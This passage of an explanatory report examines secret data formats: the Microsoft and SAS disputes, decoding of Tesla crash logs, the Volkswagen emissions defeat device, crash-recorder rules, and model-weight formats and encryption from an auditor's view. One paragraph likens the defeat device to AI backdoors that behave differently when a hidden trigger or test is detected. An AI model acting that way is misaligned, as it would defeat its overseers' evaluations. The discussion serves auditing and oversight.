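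SAS lost on copyright in Europe, but it won about $79 million from WPL over the same software in North Carolina, in a case decided largely on the SAS licence's ban on reverse engineering. SAS then tried to collect the money in England. According to *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd*, a summary of the English litigation, the American judgment contradicted decisions that the UK and European courts had already made. The English judge refused to enforce it in December 2018.

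In Europe too, a publisher can use a contract to impose confidentiality on anyone who accepts its documentation, because the directive otherwise leaves trade secret and contract law intact. The rights in Articles 5 and 6 belong only to people with the right to use a copy of the program. A customer who uses software over the internet usually receives no copy, and so has nothing to decompile.

### The duty to tell: Microsoft v Commission

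None of these rules stops a publisher from staying silent. The case that did most to change this began on 15 September 1998, when a vice-president of Sun Microsystems, a maker of servers, wrote to Microsoft asking for the complete information that Sun's operating system, Solaris, would need to work with Windows networks. Paul Maritz of Microsoft replied three weeks later that Microsoft had already published this information, and that Sun held 32 subscriptions to the service that carried it. He added that Microsoft had no plans to adapt Active Directory, its new system for tracking users and their permissions, to run on Solaris. Sun complained to the European Commission on 10 December, five days after Bill Gates' message about Office documents. The judgment that eventually followed, reprinted in *Full text* (Fortt, 2007), quotes much of the correspondence.

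The dispute concerned protocols rather than files. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers send each other. A message could carry "Ann, 40" in the same six bytes as a file, but a program that uses a protocol also has to send each message at the right time and answer the ones it receives correctly. Sun wanted to sell "work group" servers, which store an office's shared files, run its printers and check who its users are. To work with Windows, these servers had to follow the protocols it used.

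On 24 March 2004, the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by refusing to supply this information and, separately, by tying its media player to Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million for both abuses. By then Windows had more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems, and Microsoft had at least 60% of the market for work group servers. The Commission ordered Microsoft to give rival server makers "complete and accurate specifications" of the protocols, but did not require it to hand over source code.

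Outside developers had already tried to do without Microsoft's help. They used reverse engineering to write Samba, a free program that let Linux computers provide some of the services of a Windows server. Windows 2000, the first version with Active Directory, set Samba back badly. As late as October 2003, Linux servers could join an Active Directory network only as ordinary members, not as the servers that authenticate users.

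Microsoft argued that rivals had five other ways to connect their servers to Windows. Free Software Foundation Europe, which supported the Commission in court, agreed that all five were realistic but said they left out authentication, the step in which a server checks a user's identity. Microsoft had tied Windows PCs closely to its own authentication servers. Microsoft conceded that none of the five achieved as much interoperability as the Commission wanted.

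Samba's setback suggests that outsiders may not always work out a format, even when they have the product. Samba's developers could own every version of Windows and record every message it sent. They still fell behind, because the protocols were large and a new release could change them. The people who defeated Nikon's and Apple's schemes had a much easier job, because Nikon had scrambled one setting and Apple had added one number.

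### Documents that nobody could use

Microsoft appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime. The court's president refused on 22 December 2004, so Microsoft had to start explaining its protocols. To check the results, the Commission appointed a monitoring trustee, the computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a shortlist Microsoft had drawn up.

Barrett concluded that programmers who tried to build something from the documentation would be "wholly and completely unable to proceed". He called using it "an absolutely frustrating, time-consuming and ultimately fruitless task" and thought its whole conception was flawed. His verdict appears in a Commission press release of December 2005, which a Dutch politics site carries as *Microsoft hangt een dagelijkse boete boven het hoofd*.

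Microsoft (2005) objected that it had revised the documents the week before, within days of receiving new comments, and that neither Barrett nor the Commission had read the new version. It said it had answered more than 100 requests and that the Commission had changed its requirements each time. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the new documents had not arrived. According to the Associated Press' *EU threatens Microsoft with penalties* (2005), he added that Microsoft's last letter had promised little more than corrected web links and formatting.

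Out-Law News' *Microsoft meets antitrust ruling deadline, attacks Commission* reported that, early in 2006, Microsoft said it had put more than 30,000 hours of work into the documentation and produced over 12,000 pages. It also offered each licensee 500 hours of technical support. These figures do not contradict Barrett, because a company can write 12,000 pages and still leave out what an outsider needs. A better test is whether programmers can build something from the specification alone, as with JPEG 2000. Barrett's question was close to that test.

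The Commission agreed with Barrett and with TAEUS, a second technical adviser. In *12 juli* (2006), it announced a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for the 187 days to 20 June 2006, and threatened up to €3 million a day from the end of July. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, blamed the "lack of clarity" in the original decision and said the company had worked in good faith for two years (*Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission*, 2006).

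### Microsoft's reasons and the answers to them

The Court of First Instance ruled on the appeal on 17 September 2007. It explained in its press summary (Court of First Instance, 2007) that even a dominant company may normally refuse to license what it owns. Refusal becomes an abuse if rivals in a neighbouring market can't do without the licence, if the refusal would shut out effective competition there, and if it keeps a new product from customers who may want it, unless the company shows an objective justification. The court found that the Commission had been entitled to treat the three conditions as met, so the remaining question was whether Microsoft had shown such a justification.

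Microsoft relied on intellectual property and argued that having to share the technology would remove its incentive to create more. The judges answered that if ownership alone could justify refusing to license, no refusal could ever be an abuse. Microsoft later added that the technology was secret, valuable and innovative. The judges replied that Microsoft had itself chosen to keep the technology secret, and they saw no reason to protect a secret better than a patented invention, which its owner has had to publish. The Commission had also said that some of the information might be "a purely arbitrary convention", as byte order is.

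The court called Microsoft's arguments about incentives "vague, general and theoretical". It noted that software companies normally disclose this kind of information, because products that work with others are worth more, and that Microsoft had done so too until it was well established in the server market. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the Gates message, because it concerns what Microsoft disclosed and when. Katz and Shapiro's model also predicts the same change as a firm's market share grows.

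Microsoft also feared copying, and had warned in 2005 that documenting the internal workings of Windows could lead to "clones of parts of the Windows operating system". The court answered that the order covered what the software had to do, and that rivals would have to write their own code to do it.

Microsoft defended its refusal in Europe solely on intellectual property grounds, though it had raised security in the United States. In May 2002 Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified in the American antitrust case that some disclosures would help attackers and that one protocol contained a flaw that made it dangerous to publish. The US settlement included a narrow exception for such concerns. Microsoft could withhold parts of a protocol, including keys, if disclosing them would compromise particular installations of systems such as encryption or authentication, but it had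 to license the rest.

That is a sensible place to draw the line. A well-designed lock stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Allchin's flawed protocol is a harder case, because publishing it could have exposed customers to attack. But a flaw only justifies delaying publication until the company has fixed it, not keeping the protocol secret permanently.

Microsoft did win on the monitoring trustee. The Commission had wanted the trustee to have full access to the source code of the relevant products, because only a comparison with the code could show whether a specification was complete and accurate. The court annulled the arrangement, holding that the Commission could not pass its powers of investigation to someone who would act independently of it, with no time limit and at Microsoft's expense. The Commission could still use those powers itself, hire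 an expert and show the expert what it had found, so the court did not rule out inspecting secret code on behalf of the public.

### Publication in 2008

The last dispute was over the price. Microsoft had first asked licensees for 2.98% of their product revenue for the information alone, and more for patents. On 22 October 2007, five weeks after the judgment, it accepted a flat fee of €10,000.

Microsoft (2008) then announced four "interoperability principles" on 21 February. It put more than 30,000 pages of Windows protocol documentation on its website for anyone to read without a licence or a fee. It had previously released them only under a trade secret licence. Companies selling products based on the protocols might still need to license Microsoft's patents, but it promised not to sue open-source developers for writing such products or distributing them non-commercially.

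Microsoft described the principles as a step towards meeting its obligations under the 2007 judgment. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told reporters that the company had acted "of our own accord", but eWeek reported that he also acknowledged that the principles reflected its legal situation. *Unchained Software*, a report on InternetNews.com, quoted an EU official who welcomed any genuine move but said the EU had "seen similar statements in the past".

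Six days later the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million, which MediaLaws says was for the unreasonable prices Microsoft had charged before 22 October 2007. The competition commissioner said such prices had made the offer of information "pointless", Out-Law News reported. In June 2012 the court lowered the penalty to €860 million because the Commission had itself let Microsoft restrict open-source distribution until September 2007, according to SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012). Microsoft's fine and penalties totalled about €1.64 billion, although part of the original fine was for the media player.

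Microsoft published the specifications of the older Office formats in the same month, but the antitrust case was not the immediate cause. In Microsoft's *Mapping documents in the binary format (.doc; .xls; .ppt)*, Brian Jones, a manager on the Office team, wrote in January 2008 that several countries' standards bodies had asked for them while deciding whether to approve Microsoft's newer XML format as an international standard. ABC News' *Some Microsoft Office File Formats Join Open Specs* gives the same account. A rival format, OpenDocument, had already been approved in 2006, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to help.

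The documents were also less secret than the news coverage suggested. Anyone had been able to get them free by email since 2006, and Jones wrote that hundreds of companies had done so, including IBM and Sun. One puzzled reader of the post remembered Microsoft saying for years that it could not document the formats without revealing how Office worked internally. Another replied that Microsoft had supplied documentation on request since Office 97.

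Jones (2008) announced the downloads on 15 February in *Binary Documentation (.doc, .xls, .ppt) and Translator Project Site are now live*. Readers soon found that the Word document did not cover Word 2007 and that the macro language VBA was missing altogether. One reader guessed that these were Microsoft's real internal documents, which would be sufficient for programmers who could look up the rest in the source code. On 30 June Microsoft (2008) posted nearly 5,000 more pages on the same formats.

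If the reader was right, the gaps could have arisen without bad faith. People who have the source code don't notice what their documentation leaves out, which may also explain some of the problems Barrett found in the server documents. It would also explain why the Commission wanted someone to check the specifications against the code.

### Five predictions

If the software record is a guide to other closed formats, it supports the following predictions, though some much better than others.

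1. The companies with the most to lose from compatibility will hide their formats. Market share alone does not decide this. Adobe published the PDF specification even though it led the market, presumably because its paid tools were worth more if everyone could read the files.

2. Secrecy will fail where outsiders hold the data. It failed within days or weeks when the secret was a single setting or number. Large formats that keep changing can stay ahead of outsiders for years, as the Windows protocols did.

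3. When secrecy fails, publishers will turn to authentication, contracts or complexity. Apple's checksum and SAS's licence are clear examples of the first two. Complexity is harder to interpret, because it was often there from the start, for reasons that had nothing to do with rivals.

4. Disclosure will come late and under pressure, and will at first be incomplete. Sun asked for the protocols in 1998, and nine years passed before Microsoft offered them at a price the Commission accepted. The pressure need not come from a court. Nikon gave way after five months of public complaint, and the standards bodies got the Office formats posted within weeks.

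5. Companies will give security as a reason for secrecy, and will sometimes be right. This prediction has the thinnest support, since it rests mainly on Allchin's testimony and the exception in the US settlement. A company with a real security concern should be willing to release everything except its keys and the details of flaws it has not yet fixed.

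## Secret data formats in accident and emissions investigations

In the disputes over the Office, Nikon and Windows formats, outsiders mostly wanted to make compatible products. A crash investigator wants to know what a machine did, and may have legal powers that makers of competing products lack. Cars are a good test of whether secrecy affects investigators the same way, because they record a great deal and their makers publish little about it. *I Know Where You Parked Last Summer* (2020), a study of the data on cars' internal networks, found no official or objective source on what cars collect.

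### Tesla's driving logs

After a Tesla Model S crashed in the Netherlands in 2016, Dutch officials could not read the car's data, according to Jalopnik's *You Can Now Directly Read Data Logs From Tesla Vehicles*. They had to rely on Tesla's statement that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had been off. Even after Tesla released a tool for reading basic crash data, investigators still had to send the more detailed log files to the company because only Tesla had software that could interpret them.

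In October 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the Dutch government's forensic laboratory, announced that it had decoded the logs of the Tesla Models S, X, Y and 3. Its investigators first looked for structure in the log files. They then reverse engineered the firmware (built-in software) of the gateway, the computer that manages the logs, and checked their results against signals recorded from the car's internal network. When they drove a Model S to test the accuracy of its logs, the recorded speed was within about 1 km/h of the actual speed, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better road crash investigations* (2021).

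The NFI's methods suggest that the main obstacle was an unpublished format. News reports called the data encrypted, but the NFI also described it as "coded". If Tesla had encrypted the logs with a key kept only on its own servers, studying the files and the car's firmware would probably not have been enough to read them.

The logs recorded speed, steering angle, braking, accelerator position and what Autopilot was doing. One car stored data for about a year and a half before new data overwrote it, according to *Congressen van de Europese vereniging van verkeersongevallen-onderzoekers* (Damen, 2023), a Dutch prosecutor's summary of two conferences of accident investigators.

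In that case a Tesla had run into the back of an Opel that braked hard. The Tesla's driver said that Autopilot was on and that the car had not braked. The data showed that the Tesla had been going faster than the Opel, started braking 1.5 seconds after it and hit it at 38 km/h. The driver had braked within a normal reaction time, but the Tesla had been following too closely. Cyprus Mail (2021) quoted Aart Spek, the NFI investigator, asking a question that could not be answered from the logs: "Who is responsible for the following distance: the car or the driver?"

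*Tesla's secretive Autopilot data cracked by Dutch forensic scientists* (Carey, 2021) describes a fatal crash for which the findings were more conclusive. The driver had switched on only the adaptive cruise control, without noticing that the lane-keeping system was off, and then looked away for too long, so the car drifted into the other lane.

The NFI could have asked Tesla for the data, as Dutch authorities had done before. Tesla had complied, but NL Times' *Data collected by Tesla cars a goldmine for accident investigators* (2021) explains that the authorities needed a summons and received only the signals they requested, for the period they requested. The NFI found that this left out a lot of useful data, because the logs held every recorded signal. A prosecutor who asks for speed and braking data will not learn from Tesla's response that the car also recorded the distance to the car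 ahead. "You cannot claim what you do not know," said Francis Hoogendijk, who led the decoding work. The NFI also said it wanted to examine the logs objectively, and a manufacturer that may be partly to blame for a crash is not a neutral source.

The NFI did not find that Tesla had falsified any data. In several criminal cases, investigators had both the car's data and Tesla's server copy, and Damen reports that they found no differences between the two. Tesla's answers were accurate but incomplete, and the secrecy did the most harm by hiding which records existed. The NFI told Computable, a Belgian technology site, that it did not know whether other carmakers kept equally detailed records, and suggested that international rules could require carmakers to disclose what they store.

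According to the NFI, Tesla encrypts the data to keep its technology from other manufacturers and to protect drivers' privacy. Tesla did not respond to requests for comment, so we have only the laboratory's account of Tesla's motives. The first reason fits premise 1. The second is also plausible. The logs contain no GPS positions, but Hoogendijk pointed out that someone who knows where a car was at one moment can roughly reconstruct its route from its speed and steering. Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to a particular driver's logs, but a poor reason to withhold a list of the signals that every car records, because the list would reveal nothing about anyone.

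Decoding the format helps only if investigators can get the files. Damen's summary mentions a newer practice in which Tesla's cars uploaded their logs and then deleted the local copies. A forensic examiner could still recover the deleted files. If that fails, prosecutors have to get the data from Tesla, and Damen asks how they can lawfully obtain it from servers outside the EU.

### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

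On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022.

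According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" immediately after the crash that included what its cameras had detected. The servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Electrek (2025), in an article very critical of Tesla, puts the upload within about three minutes of the crash. A Tesla software engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably also deleted the copy in its central database.

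About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, David Riso, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day.

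For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The hacker objected because starting the computer could install updates and overwrite deleted files. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed that he could extract the data himself. That October, he searched an exact copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot.

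Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. The plaintiffs' lawyers said too much had happened for it to be an accident. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

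They also disagreed about what the data proved. The hacker turned the data into a video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot detected the danger and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Smith argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and said Tesla would have loved to have this evidence from the start. As in the Dutch collision, the data showed what the car had detected but not who was responsible.

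The secret format was a small part of the plaintiffs' problem. The hacker's knowledge of Tesla's computers mattered, but he needed only minutes with the copy, while the plaintiffs had spent years trying to get the data. They were also lucky that the Highway Patrol had kept the computers and that nothing had overwritten the snapshot. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend on what Tesla finds on its servers.

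In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled separately. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

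It is hard to tell how much the missing data influenced the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of what was wrong with Autopilot's design: that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla did too little to make sure they paid attention. Neither theory depends on the snapshot. Tesla called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

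Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only the compensation Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August.

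### Volkswagen's emissions software

Engineers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating without needing to see its software. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The team put portable analysers in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. On the road, the Jetta produced 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test on rollers in a California government laboratory.

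The results showed a problem but not its cause, and Volkswagen took advantage of that. For more than a year after the university published its findings in May 2014, the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled nearly 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. They and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions properly. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

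The regulators got this explanation by threatening to withhold approval, without decoding anything. Volkswagen's secrecy also served to get its cars approved and had little to do with rivals. US rules require carmakers to declare features that weaken emissions controls in normal driving, and regulators would not have approved the cars if Volkswagen had made an honest declaration.

Moritz Contag and colleagues described the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017). They studied the firmware of Bosch engine computers, using internal technical documents that circulated among people who modify cars. After the engine started, Volkswagen's software tracked the time and the distance travelled and compared them with upper and lower limits based on the official tests. In the European test of the time, a car covered just over 4 km in the first 780 seconds. A car on a motorway would soon exceed the distance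 limit, and the software would then switch to a mode with weaker emissions controls. The documents described this as part of an "acoustic" function, a name that suggested its purpose was to reduce engine noise.

Some versions also checked the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a test on rollers. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that it had added this check to cars already on the road through software updates. It had told customers that the updates would improve their cars.

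Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search about 900 firmware versions for the same mechanism, and found a possible defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. It reduced exhaust cleaning 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European test took less than 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler denied using illegal defeat devices.

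Anyone with a car and an emissions analyser could repeat the road tests, but the tests could not distinguish cheating from a badly designed engine. The code analysis showed that the software recognised when a car was being tested, and the researchers could search hundreds of versions without driving a car. However, they already knew roughly what to look for, and code cannot show who ordered the cheating or why. Prosecutors needed internal documents and witnesses to establish that.

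A defeat device resembles the backdoors that worry Casper and colleagues, because both change behaviour in response to a trigger that the tester does not know. Outside engineers caught Volkswagen's device because they left the laboratory and drove the cars under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. If they had only repeated the official test more carefully, they would have kept getting clean results.

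### Rules that make safety records readable

The ETSC has for years urged carmakers to make crash data easily accessible, including data on driver assistance. It says most European crash investigators do not routinely have this data. US regulators have made part of it readable, and aviation and election authorities have tackled similar problems in different ways.

**Car event data recorders.** An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The US rule on these recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require cars to have one, but if a light vehicle does, it must record 15 items:

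| Subject | Required data |
|---|---|
| Force of the crash | Change in speed over time, the largest change, and when it occurred |
| Driving before the crash | Speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on |
| Belts and airbags | Driver's belt, airbag warning lamp, and when the driver's and passenger's front airbags deployed |
| The record itself | Number of engine starts at the crash and at download, number of impacts, time between them, and whether the recording is complete |

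The rule also sets the range and precision of each item. Speed, for instance, must be accurate to within 1 km/h, but the rule does not specify which bytes must hold it. In 2004 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which wrote the rule, proposed making carmakers file enough technical information for other companies to build readers. The final 2006 version requires only that each carmaker ensure, by a licence or otherwise, that a suitable retrieval tool is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. A format can therefore remain secret even though police officers and crash experts can buy a tool to read the data.

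This was a real improvement. In 2010, before the rule took effect, the Associated Press reported that until recently Toyota had had only one laptop in the United States that could read its recorders. But the tool only has to retrieve the items on the list, which do not include driver assistance. A record limited to those items would have shown McGee's speed and braking but not whether Autopilot was on. The digital tachographs that EU law requires in heavy lorries have the same gap. They record more than the law prescribes, and Damen reports that a speaker at one of the conferences ended by asking how investigators could get the extra data.

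Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for certain federal investigations, emergency medical care and safety research.

Aviation authorities require airlines and other operators to keep the information needed to interpret their flight recorder data. A typical flight data recorder stores a stream of 12-bit numbers, each between 0 and 4,095, and their arrangement can differ even between aircraft of the same model. If the seventh number recorded in a given second is 1,000 and stands for airspeed in quarter-knots, the aircraft was flying at 250 knots. An investigator who took the same number for altitude in units of 8 feet would get 8,000 feet, and nothing in the recording would reveal the mistake.

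US rules therefore require airlines to keep enough documentation to convert the recorded numbers into ordinary units. EU rules require operators to keep such documents up to date. Investigators can then get both the recording and the documentation needed to read it, without the operator having to publish either. Many airlines also use the documentation to check their own flights for signs of danger.

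The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes flight data with its investigation files, but federal law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings. It can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The EU also restricts the use of flight data outside safety investigations and maintenance. These restrictions do not stop investigators from finding the cause of an accident, because investigators can read all of this material.

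**Voting systems.** The Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0, which the US Election Assistance Commission adopted in February 2021, contain the most open formats of the three. They require voting systems to import, export and report data in a form that other products can use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes common formats for this purpose. One covers cast vote records, which are electronic records of the choices on each ballot. Another covers event logs, which record, for example, when officials opened the polls or when a machine rejected a ballot. The formats use text notations that label each value, so Ann's entry would contain the word "age" next to the number 40. Manufacturers must also document their machines' event codes.

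An auditor can use the published formats to write one program for several manufacturers' machines, without reverse engineering any of them. The guidelines are voluntary at the federal level, though, and each state decides whether to require them. They also leave the voting software largely confidential, since manufacturers give the source code to accredited laboratories for testing but do not have to publish it.

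Election officials hold the records, and state law determines who else may see them. San Francisco publishes its cast vote records online. North Carolina treats them as confidential, because a record from a very small precinct could reveal how a particular person voted. A common format doesn't change that risk, so a state can adopt one without publishing its records.

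## Whether the format of model weights keeps auditors out

Dutch forensic scientists had to decode Tesla's logs before they could use them. An auditor who received a file of AI model weights would probably have an easier start, because the format most developers use to share weights is public and very simple, but auditors of the leading closed models rarely receive that file.

### What a stored model contains

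A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies and adds with. They come in arrays, most of which are grids with rows and columns. To use an array, a program needs its shape, its number type, its position in the file, and its name, which shows where in the model the array belongs.

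The number type is the rule for turning bytes into a number. Two common types, F16 and BF16, both use two bytes per number, but BF16 covers a wider range with less precision. The bytes `00 3C`, low byte first, stand for 1 in F16 and 1/128 in BF16, so reading them with the wrong type gives a valid but incorrect number.

In a report on securing weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) wrote that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. Two terabytes would hold about 60,000 arrays of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, at two bytes per number. Developers usually split such a model into many files and add an index that lists which file holds each array.

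The arrays alone are not enough to run the model. A program also needs a configuration, which records design choices such as the number of layers. Some of these choices cannot be determined from the arrays' shapes. One is the number of "attention heads", the parts of a model that work in parallel to relate words to one another. An array with 4,096 rows could contain 32 heads of 128 rows each or 64 heads of 64. The program also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, and code that carries out the calculations in the right order.

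### Safetensors, pickle and GGUF

Hugging Face's *safetensors* is the specification of a format from the company that runs the largest public site for sharing AI models. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header, low byte first.
2. The header is readable text that lists each array's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions.
3. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, row by row, with no gaps.

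A file with a single array of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers could begin with these eight bytes and this header:

`52 00 00 00 00 00 00 00`

`{"layers.0.query":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096,4096],"data_offsets":[0,33554432]}}`

The header is 82 characters long (52 in base 16). The array holds 16,777,216 two-byte numbers, or 33,554,432 bytes, which matches the end position in the header. The whole file is 33,554,522 bytes long, and the first 90 bytes describe the layout of the rest.

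A program that read the header length with the high byte first would get a length of about six billion billion bytes. It would stop at once, because the format limits headers to 100 MB. The format has no such check for the weights. Like the byte order, the choice of JSON, the text notation used in the header, was "pretty arbitrary", according to the specification.

Hugging Face created safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle, Python's built-in serialization tool, which programmers often used to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can run any code, so loading a stranger's model could start a malicious program. Safetensors files contain only data, and they load faster because a program can use the header to find the arrays it needs and skip the others. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open model, onto eight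 chips from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

*GGUF* specifies another public format, in which a single file holds all the information needed to load a model. The guide *GGUF format* lists some of this information, including the type of architecture, the number of layers and attention heads, and the type of tokenizer. The user still needs a program that can run that architecture.

The makers of these formats wanted other people's programs to read the files, which is the opposite of the purpose in premise 1. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of models use safetensors and that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now holds its trademark. Developers who publish their weights often use safetensors, so auditors of those models can start work without decoding anything.

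### What closed developers have disclosed

Less is public about how the closed developers store their weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists ten notable controls that protect "multi-terabyte model weights". The published list mentions neither a secret file format nor encryption of the stored weights, although the company redacted some of the text. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the next report, a security blogger describes the same ten controls and says Anthropic redacted caveats on six.

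OpenAI has said more about who holds its weights than how it stores them. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement that OpenAI shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft. Other companies could use its most capable models only through an online interface.

None of this shows that either company has a secret format. They might use safetensors, a modified version of it, or something designed for their own computers. Microsoft had to decide whether to explain .doc files because millions of customers had them. A developer that never sends out its weights doesn't face that decision, and may have left its format undocumented simply because nobody outside the company needs it.

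### A file without a specification, and a specification without a file

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a complete, unencrypted set of weights in an undocumented format, without the configuration, tokenizer or code. The auditor would first look for a readable header. If there isn't one, the auditor can look for clues in the numbers. Trained weights mostly lie close to zero. If the auditor reads BF16 weights as F16, every weight between about 0.00003 and 2 in size comes out between 0.5 and 2. Having almost no values near zero is a clear sign of the wrong number type.

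The arrays' shapes are harder to find. A block of 16,777,216 numbers could be 4,096 by 4,096 or 2,048 by 8,192, but the output of one array is often the input of the next, so their shapes have to fit together. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

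The auditor would have to find the number of attention heads by trying the likely values. Without the tokenizer, the model would produce numbers instead of words, and the auditor would have to work out which piece of text each number stands for, much like breaking a simple code. A badly reconstructed model would be easy to recognise because it produces nonsense. Small mistakes are more dangerous, because a slightly wrong formula might leave a model that writes fluently but makes more errors than the real one, and the auditor might then blame the developer for those errors. Comparing the reconstructed model's answers with the public product's would catch some of these mistakes.

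This could take days for a conventional design and perhaps months for an unusual one. In the meantime, the auditor could do some useful work, such as comparing the files of two versions to see which parts the developer changed.

Suppose a second auditor has a perfect specification, including the configuration, tokenizer and code, but no weights. This auditor could write a program to read the weight file, test it on made-up numbers, check the code for faults and prepare precise questions for the developer. The auditor could also use the public product, but could not calculate any of the weights from the specification.

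An auditor could replace the weights only by training another model. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Even then, the auditor would have a different model, which might not contain a backdoor that was in the original.

The second auditor is therefore much worse off. The first has a difficult programming job, but the second cannot examine the model's internals at all and loses whatever white-box access might have added to the audit. An auditor who has only the public interface to a closed model is in the second auditor's position, usually with less documentation. Premise 3 fails for weights because publishing the format would still leave that auditor with no weights to read.

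### Encryption and approved machines

An auditor could also have both the file and the specification but lack the key needed to decrypt the weights. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension of safetensors that leaves the header readable but encrypts each array with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. An ordinary safetensors program can open the file, but the numbers in the arrays are meaningless. In the example above, the header would still show a 4,096 by 4,096 array occupying 33,554,432 bytes. The auditor could learn the model's size and much of its structure, but nothing about its behaviour.

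The model can't run on encrypted numbers at any practical speed, so some machine has to decrypt them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanies a white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), describes how a developer could limit this to approved machines:

1. While the machine starts up, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading.
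2. The machine sends this fingerprint to a key server as proof of what it is running.
3. The key server releases the key only if the proof shows approved software in a secure configuration.
4. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. It accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed.

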